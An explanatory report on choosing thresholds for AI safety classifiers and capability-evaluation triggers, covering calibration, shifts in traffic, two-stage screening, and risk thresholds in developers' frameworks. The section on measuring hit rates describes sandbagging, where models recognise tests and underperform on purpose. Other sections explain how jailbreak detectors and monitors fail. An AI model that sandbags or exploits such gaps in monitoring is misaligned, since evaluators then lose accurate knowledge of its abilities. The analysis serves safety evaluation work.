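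### What a set of weights implies

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose a threshold from explicit weights. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these are probes, small models that read the internal activations of the language model they protect. The language model computes those activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no extra computation.

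Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on two validation sets. They gave the false alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate on attack prompts a weight of 5, because they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt.

These weights make the false alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate. Because they apply to rates, how bad one miss is relative to one false alarm depends on the base rate, as it does for HK. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm under HK and about 1,000 times as bad under these weights. If one request in 100 were an attack, a miss would be about 10 times as bad under these weights.

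### Three ways to choose the threshold

Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5. Others choose the one with the highest HK, or fix a false alarm rate and accept whatever hit rate comes with it. To compare these, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two normal curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the H of 95% at an F of 1% used above. Per million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

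| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest HK | 98 | 23,500 | 0.4% | 9,999 |
| 0.5, calibrated on a half-harmful test set | 98 | 23,500 | 0.4% | 9,999 |
| F fixed at 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,600 |
| F fixed at 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 120 |
| 0.5, calibrated on real traffic | 37 | 8 | 82% | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 can be at either end of the range of thresholds, so it can't be interpreted without checking what the classifier's scores mean. It is the HK threshold if the scores are probabilities learned from a balanced test set, but it lets through almost two thirds of the harmful requests if they are probabilities that are right for real traffic.

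Scores from real classifiers may fit neither case. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, two models trained specifically for this task, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may make such classifiers look worse than they are.

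The result also suggests that the scores are too low to be read as probabilities. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1. In the benchmark's two largest subsets, harmful and harmless cases are about equally common, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67, and the best threshold should be at least 0.33. Copying the 0.1 threshold to another setting is risky, however, because it suits F1 on a test set with many harmful prompts and could produce many false alarms in traffic where harm is rare.

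Tasawong and colleagues gave the same job to Gemma-3 27B, a general model with no special training for it. The model flagged too much, and its results were almost the same at every threshold. This would happen if nearly all of its scores were close to 0 or 1. Such a classifier can't be tuned to a budget because it has few operating points to choose from.

The choice between HK and a fixed false alarm rate also comes up in detecting machine-written text. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) fixes the false alarm rate, because a false alarm may mean accusing a student of cheating. The paper also describes choosing the threshold with the highest HK, which is common in benchmarks. That method does not control the false alarm rate, but the paper reports that the resulting rates were competitive in practice.

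This probably depends on how well their detector works. On their main tests it separated human and machine text almost perfectly, so many thresholds would have produced few errors of either kind, and the two methods would have roughly agreed. After one type of paraphrasing, its hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 97% to 24%. The area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one, fell from 0.99 to 0.82. The two methods diverge at that level of accuracy. If the scores follow normal curves, the HK threshold would misclassify about a quarter of human texts as machine-written.

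A fixed false alarm rate is practical because a developer needs only harmless examples to set it. But it doesn't limit misses, and the cost ratio it implies changes with the base rate (see the earlier section on costs).

### Calibration error

To set a threshold for a target false alarm rate q, the developer scores m harmless cases and finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than a share q of them. The false alarm rate in later use, called the realised rate, will differ from q because the sample was random. Liang and Li prove a limit on the difference. If the scores are continuous and later cases come from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

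$$\text{realised } F \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

(The theorem also limits how far the rate can fall below the target, and that bound includes an extra 1/m term.) At δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.10 for m = 200 and about 0.014 for m = 10,000. If a threshold is set for a 5% rate on 200 cases, the rate is therefore guaranteed only to stay below about 15%.

For small budgets this guarantee is nearly useless. A 0.1% target set on 10,000 cases could, as far as the bound goes, turn into 1.5%. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once. For the one threshold actually chosen, the realised rate follows a beta distribution, which gives much narrower ranges:

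| Target q | Harmless cases | Upper limit from the bound | Range of the realised rate in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 14.6% | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.4% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 1,000 cases, the threshold for a 0.1% budget depends on the one or two highest scores. The check in step 5 has the same problem. Liang and Li report hit rates at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, but their main test set has only 1,000 human texts, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.1%. They acknowledge this and interpolate the ROC curve to get the figures.

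Harmless cases are easy to find because nearly all traffic is harmless. But calibrating on raw traffic without labeling it fixes the share of all requests that the classifier flags, rather than only the harmless ones. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 requests contains about ten harmful ones. These make little difference if the developer allows 100 flags in the sample. If the developer allows only ten, the harmful requests could account for all of them, and the threshold would be far stricter than intended.

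### When real traffic differs from the calibration sample

The guarantee fails if later cases come from a different source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly it fails for five jailbreak detectors, each run on four open models. These detectors look for prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Four of them use the model's internal signals, and the fifth, a simpler one, measures how unusual the text is.

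In one study, researchers set detection thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, taken from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections. On ToxicChat, the MTK detector's actual false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

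The small calibration sample of 200 doesn't explain the result. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the measured rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that. When they recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. The curated prompts got lower scores than real ones, so the threshold ended up too low. An automatic process labeled the WildChat prompts, so some may not have been harmless, but removing the openly suspicious ones changed little.

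Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false alarms back near 5% but lowered hit rates. MTK's average hit rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave the higher rate had also flagged about a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, none of the four detectors that use internal signals had an average hit rate above 41.6% on any model.

Small calibration errors can greatly change the hit rate at such thresholds. For one group of test prompts, MTK's hit rate on Llama-2 rose from 11% to 100% as the realised false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a 5% target, a sample of 200 could easily produce either false alarm rate.

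Production traffic can also trigger fewer refusals than the calibration data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The three systems they calibrated this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of requests in production. That is better for users, but with lower thresholds the systems could have caught more harmful content and still refused no more than 0.1% of requests.

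Detectors trained only on safe data are especially vulnerable to changes in traffic, because they flag whatever looks unfamiliar. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) gave such detectors harmless text from two sources missing from their training data. The detectors wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of it. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data cut the false alarm rate to 4.1% or less. The adjustment used samples from the same two sources as the test, so false alarms might rise again with text from a third unfamiliar source.

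### Screening in two stages

A cheap first classifier can check everything and pass only suspicious cases to a better one. Take the classifier from the first table as the second stage. Put in front of it a cheap one with an H of 99% and an F of 5%, and block a request only if both flag it:

| | Requests the better classifier checks | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier alone | 100% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
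| Two stages, independent errors | 5% | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Two stages, false alarms correlated at 0.2 | 5% | 94 | 4,840 | 1.9% |
| Two stages, all of the second's false alarms shared | 5% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the errors are independent, the first stage removes 95% of the false alarms and loses only one hit. If the better classifier's scores follow the normal curves used earlier, raising its threshold instead until it made 500 false alarms would leave about 75 hits.

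But two classifiers are seldom independent. Both may react to the same alarming words in a chemistry student's question. The joint false alarm rate is

$$F_1F_2 + \rho\sqrt{F_1(1-F_1)F_2(1-F_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on harmless requests. When both rates are small, the second term soon outweighs the first, and a correlation of only 0.2 makes false alarms almost ten times as common as under independence. At about 0.44, the first stage has already flagged everything that the second would wrongly flag. The second stage then costs less to run, but users see just as many wrong refusals.

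The first stage also limits the overall hit rate, because the second stage checks only what the first flags. The first stage's threshold should therefore be low. The extra false alarms are acceptable because they only lead to another check.

Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems. In the earlier one, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The later system replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. That is about an eighth of the earlier system's total, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

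For each case passed on, their later system averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier, with nearly equal weight, rather than requiring both stages to flag the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked much better together than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, which somewhat overstates how well the combinations perform. They also measured the correlation on attempts to misuse the model. It could be different on harmless traffic, where it determines how many false alarms a second check removes.

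Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on their probe. The probe cleared prompts with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars were wide. If the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, Gemini can't correct the error because the prompt is never sent to it.

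### Published figures for safety classifiers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published some error rates in research papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the predecessor of the systems above, and Cunningham and colleagues quote its refusal rate in production.

| Classifier | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Production traffic | 0.38% refused |
| Constitutional Classifiers | MMLU chemistry questions | F = 1.5% |
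| Constitutional Classifiers | GPQA chemistry questions | F = 26% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Production traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged |
| Gemini research probe | Ordinary coding prompts | F = 0.7% |
| Gemini research probe | Harmless security questions | F = 6.7% |
| Gemini research probe | Short attack prompts | H = 91% |
| Gemini research probe | Automatically generated attack prompts | H = 58% |

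The production figures are flag rates, not false alarm rates, because they include harmful requests that the classifier correctly stopped. The two rates are close when harmful requests are rare. If 0.01% of requests were harmful and the newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic, its false alarm rate would be between 0.04% and 0.05%, and at most a fifth of its flags could be correct. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful requests the system catches, since a program that refused a random 0.05% of requests would have the same flag rate.

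The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

An average over all traffic can hide a group of users who are often refused. The older system wrongly flagged about one in four chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. If such questions made up 0.1% of traffic, these false alarms would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but they would make the service nearly unusable for the chemists asking them. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally had lower false alarm rates on these questions at the same level of robustness. False alarm rates may also differ between languages, since Tasawong and colleagues found that classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts less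 well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the weakest. A developer should check F separately for each large group of users and for specialists whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

The Gemini figures come from research test sets, not from the probes that Google deployed. They include both H and F, but each varies so much with the type of prompt that no single pair of values describes the classifier.

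The table gives neither a hit rate on live traffic nor the share of real flags that reviewers confirmed. Cunningham and colleagues report that people paid to break the system had one serious success in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it is not a hit rate, because it doesn't include the number of harmful attempts the classifier flagged.

### Monitoring after release

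A hit rate on live traffic is missing partly because it is hard to measure. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of every million requests, and reviewers confirm 100 of those flags. To look for misses, they read 100,000 unflagged requests and find one that is harmful. This suggests 10 misses per million and a hit rate of 91%. But a single case is compatible with 0.25 to 56 misses per million, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 64% to almost 100%. Reading more of the unflagged requests that scored just below the threshold would narrow the range if most misses are there.

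The flag rate is much easier to track, but misses barely change it. With a base rate of 0.01%, an F of 0.05% and an H of 95%, the classifier flags 0.0595% of traffic. If users found a way around it and H fell to zero, it would still flag 0.05%. That drop of a sixth in the flag rate could easily pass for an ordinary change in traffic. Developers also need to run known harmful prompts through the live system regularly, and to add more as people find new ways to misuse the model.

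If the flag rate rises, either harmful requests or false alarms have become more common. Reviewing a few hundred recent flags will usually show which. If false alarms have increased, the developer can recalibrate on recent harmless traffic and check the new threshold on a separate sample. A probe needs recalibrating whenever the developer updates the model it reads, even if the traffic stays the same, because the same request will produce different activations.

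## Deciding when a capability evaluation should trigger safeguards

A capability evaluation leads to one decision about one model, and the developer may never learn whether that decision was right, whereas it can recalibrate a screening classifier on fresh traffic as often as it likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for developers' promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

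Adding safeguards is a hit if the model has the dangerous ability and a false alarm if it doesn't. Giving a model with that ability only the ordinary safeguards is a miss.

### Harm, capability and test result

People often use the word "threshold" for three different things:

- The harm limit is the amount of harm, taking its probability into account, that somebody judges unacceptable.
- The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would probably exceed that limit.
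- The trigger is the test result at which the developer acts.

A model that has memorized the test answers can reach the trigger without having the ability. A model that does have the ability can still stay within the harm limit if only a few trusted people can use it.

Other industries start from the harm limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They would like AI developers to set such limits, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They also worry that a limit on estimated risk would reward developers for producing low estimates. They therefore recommend using harm limits to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

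Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try this for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attempts per year}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{harm per success}$$

They do this with and without AI and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the model's weights.

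For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the result is $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a harm limit of $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic risks. To stay below that limit, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Whether a model exceeds the limit can therefore depend on who can use it.

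These figures are only illustrations. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the true cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, and they left out the help AI gives to defenders. The law's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while their total adds up many small ones.

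Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that does not depend on this calculation. A developer would have to add safeguards if its model sometimes completed all 32 steps of an attack on TLO, a simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had done so, and they argue that a change from never to sometimes is harder to dispute than any particular success rate.

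This makes the trigger easy to check but does not tie it to the harm limit. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and a model could make these worse without being able to take over a network. If the estimates are even roughly right, a model could cause more than $1 billion in harm well before it reached the trigger.

### What developers' frameworks leave open

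*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No developer stated a harm limit that combined severity with probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not specify an acceptable probability of such harm. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical triggers because they relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker). The scores measure developers' written commitments rather than their conduct, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy reviewed in the paper.

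*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A threshold of "meaningful uplift" is unlikely to meet that standard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many thresholds don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, and that many compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with people working without AI. If each model made attackers 20% more effective than the last, four releases would more than double their effectiveness, but each comparison with the previous model would show only a 20% increase.

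Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

Whether safeguards are triggered can depend more on the developer's policy than on the model's capability. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed TLO in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but this triggered no safeguards under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

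### Safety margins

Every test measures ability with some error. If the trigger is set at the capability threshold, a model whose ability is exactly at that threshold has about an even chance of scoring below it and not triggering safeguards. A safety margin lowers the trigger, which reduces misses and increases false alarms.

Suppose that a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 60% of a certain kind of task. A test with 100 independent tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which gives these error rates:

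| Trigger | Dangerous model (true rate 60%) missed | Safe model (true rate 50%) flagged | Safe model (true rate 45%) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no margin | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% | 16% |

The cost rule from earlier determines how large the margin should be. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, a model is equally likely to have a dangerous true rate of 60% or a safe one of 50%, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The trigger should then be at 43.5%, and the developer would add safeguards to 90% of the safe models. With 400 tasks, the standard error halves and the best trigger rises to about 52%. Only 20% of the safe models would get unnecessary safeguards, and fewer than 0.1% of the dangerous ones would be missed. A developer whose margin leads to too many unnecessary safeguards can therefore reduce it by testing on more tasks.

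Adding tasks to an evaluation does not remove every source of error. On TLO, models did up to 59% better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Attackers may use more tokens than the testers did, or build better tools around the model. Stelling and colleagues also want margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

Allowing a margin of just 2% below the threshold would have reversed the result of one of Anthropic's biological tests. Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, against a threshold of 2 that it had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues note that the sample was small and that Anthropic gave no confidence interval, so the true uplift could well have been above 2.

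Their own trigger for TLO has no such margin. To avoid reacting to a single lucky attempt, they require the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the interval for 1 success in 10 attempts starts at 0.25%, so their rule is the same as acting on the first success. If they had set the trigger at a success rate of 5%, the same method would have required 3 successes in 10 attempts.

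A cautious developer would look at the upper end of the interval instead. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because the model failed all 10 attempts. Ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, and bringing the upper end below 5% would take 72 failures in a row.

### Acting because danger cannot be ruled out

Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. In July, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

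Triggering safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability amounts to setting a low threshold on the probability of danger. If "ruled out" means a probability below 5%, acting on anything higher is right when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it means below 1%, the ratio is 99. A developer who says only "cannot rule out" hasn't specified the threshold, though it is presumably above zero because no test can exclude danger completely.

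With a low threshold, most precautionary ratings may be false alarms. If a developer acts on ten models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine of them will be safe. All ten decisions are still correct if missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra went further, because they concerned the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason stronger monitoring and containment during training had become more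 urgent. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had led the company to believe that Astra did meet the threshold, so waiting for that evidence would have delayed the response by several weeks.

Safeguards at this level can also disrupt legitimate use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse. This could slow or stop users' tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the rating had been wrong, users would have faced these disruptions for much less benefit.

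Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too, with the same protections as Opus 5.

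Anthropic seems to require more evidence for CB-2 than OpenAI did for Critical. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger might have decided on that evidence that the model crossed CB-2. Requiring more evidence could still be reasonable if the CB-1 safeguards, which apply either way, would prevent much of the harm from a miss.

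The wording of CB-2 has changed too. Anterola and colleagues quote the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic concedes that "many models already" cross the threshold on a literal reading, but argues that this reading does not match the risk the policy addresses. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks company policies, a model now crosses the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording may describe the danger better. But it also changes the event, so a model that counts as a miss under the old wording may be a correct negative under the new one.

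The group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that Anthropic's "no" on CB-2 rested mostly on the model's failures. In tests run by people, the model did not provide good enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical guidance. The value of this evidence depends on how often a dangerous model would have failed in the same way.

### How much a clean result proves

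Call a result clean if the test finds nothing dangerous. The strength of a clean result is the chance of getting it from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one:

$$\text{likelihood ratio of a clean result} = \frac{1-H}{1-F}$$

The lower the ratio, the stronger the evidence of safety. HK does not determine it. The three tests below all have an HK of 0.8, and the last two columns assume even odds of danger before the test:

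| H | F | Likelihood ratio, clean result | Likelihood ratio, alarm | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | No upper limit | 17% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 83% |

When a clean result is the reason for releasing a model without extra safeguards, the miss rate matters most, because a test that never misses is best for proving safety. A test with no false alarms is most useful when the goal is to prove that a model is dangerous.

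Kaur works out how strong a clean result has to be. Let L be the cost ratio, here the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds of danger before the test. By the cost rule, release is justified if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Since these are O₀ times the likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

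With a cost ratio of 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01. To convert this into a number of trials, Kaur assumes that a dangerous model produces a harmful output in a share p of trials and an acceptable model in half that share. After n independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

If p is 1%, each clean trial multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.995, and it takes 915 of them to reach 0.01. The last row of this table extends Kaur's figures to a higher cost ratio:

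| Cost ratio | Prior odds of danger | τ | Trials if p = 1% | Trials if p = 0.1% | Trials if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.001 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

A test needs ten times as many trials if the harm is ten times rarer, but only 50% more if missing the harm would be ten times as bad. So people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still roughly agree on how many trials to run, if they agree on the harm rate the test should detect.

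The number of trials also depends on the prior odds. Lowering the odds from 1:1 to 1:10 halves it, and at 1:100, with a cost ratio of 100, τ is 1 and the rule requires no test. A developer that chooses its own prior could set it low enough to avoid testing, so it should at least publish the prior before seeing the results.

#### The rule of three

A simpler calculation, known as the rule of three, needs no prior odds. If n independent trials produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n. This is because a model with harm rate p produces no harm in n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

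For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the limit is 0.57%. If people made 10,000 similar requests after release, up to 57 could succeed. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on the whole set 59% of the time. The rule gives an upper limit on the harm rate but no way to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

#### What the calculation assumes

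Kaur's sample sizes are based on only two possible harm rates. When p is 1%, the dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and the acceptable model has a rate of 0.5%. The acceptable model would then have only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without a harmful output. A developer that added safeguards after any harmful output would add them to 99% of acceptable models and 99.99% of dangerous ones. This test has an HK of only 0.01, but a clean result is very strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

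If the developer instead counted harmful outputs in the same 915 trials and acted if there were seven or more, H would be 81%, F would be 18%, and HK would be much higher, at 0.63. But a result below seven would have a likelihood ratio of 0.23, making it much weaker evidence of no danger than a negative result on the original test.

The result depends heavily on the assumed harm rates. If acceptable models never produced the harm, 459 clean trials would be enough for a τ of 0.01. But if half of all dangerous models had a harm rate of 1% and the other half 0.01%, the same 459 trials would give a likelihood ratio of 0.48, because models with the lower rate would nearly always pass.

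Comparing rates can also be the wrong test. In Kaur's example, where a dangerous model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and an acceptable one at 0.5%, a single harmful output in 520 trials counts as evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous one would have produced about five. But if the question is whether a model *can* design a weapon, one success that testers can reproduce may be enough to show that it can.

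The trials also have to be independent. With the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier example of prompt families, the required 915 trials become about 3,100. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the previous answers, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. But by Kaur's calculation, a clean campaign with an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.1 provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when p is 0.1%. Three such campaigns, run separately by different people, would bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.0014. The human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 could therefore be strong evidence even if there were few of them, but only if their hit rate was high.

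Finally, clean trials are evidence only about requests like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attacks might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check against.

### Measuring the hit rate

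When a test finds nothing, either the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Testing the same model again in the same way cannot show which is true. Evaluators need a reference model known to have the ability, so they can measure how often the test detects it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting hit rates.

A few runs on one reference model give only a rough estimate of H. If a test detects the ability in 9 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for H is 56% to 99.7%. With an F of 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a clean result could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.49. More runs would narrow the interval for that model, but a new model might have the same ability in a form that is harder to detect. Evaluators could measure F on old, weak models, but these are easy cases, and F might be higher for a model just below the threshold.

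Sandbagging lowers H further. Some models can recognize that they are being tested and do worse on purpose. If H is estimated with a reference model that does its best in every test, the estimate will be too high for a model that sandbags. Anterola and colleagues mention sandbagging as a possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's biological trials, although chance could also explain the difference.

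More testing does not solve this problem if the model underperforms consistently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model hides its ability in every campaign, and that otherwise H is 0.9 and F is 0.1 as before. The likelihood ratio after three clean campaigns is then 0.28 instead of 0.0014, and further campaigns cannot bring it below 0.25. Evaluators would have to make underperformance less likely, for example by making tests harder to recognize.

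### Why the decisions can seldom be scored

Finley could check his forecasts because a tornado came or stayed away whatever he had predicted. Capability decisions are much harder to check.

There are few models to count, so the measured hit rate is imprecise. With five dangerous models and a true hit rate of 80%, its standard error is 18 percentage points. Abilities also tend to grow from one model to the next, so each developer crosses a given threshold about once. Models far from the threshold are easy to classify, and counting them would inflate HK without showing how well the developer judges models near it.

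Which models have the ability is also uncertain. In April 2026 OpenAI was still treating its newest model, GPT-5.5, as High in biology, and Anterola and colleagues describe the model's measured uplift only as "modest". This evidence does not settle whether the precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent was a hit or a false alarm.

Developers also cannot rely on harm after release to show whether a model was dangerous. If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried, or the model may never have been dangerous. A hit therefore looks the same as a false alarm. A disaster can reveal a miss, but when attacks are rare, even misses may stay hidden. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success, so nobody can check the estimates against past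 attacks. They therefore do not propose a numerical trigger for biology.

#### Partial remedies

Later retesting can show whether a model had the ability, but not how much harm it would have caused. In Astra's case, further tests supported OpenAI's precautionary decision, though OpenAI was checking its own judgement. With one confirmed case out of one, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such decisions that are right runs from 2.5% to 100%.

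A useful programme would have outside evaluators retest all models, including those that developers had cleared, because retesting only the flagged models would reveal false alarms but no misses. The evaluators would also have to record the tools and the number of tokens used, because a model's success with much better tools does not show that the original decision to clear it was unreasonable. If a cleared model fails the retest, that is weaker evidence than a success, since the retest may also have missed the ability.

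Reference models can show whether a test works before anyone relies on it, but not whether the developer set the capability threshold correctly.

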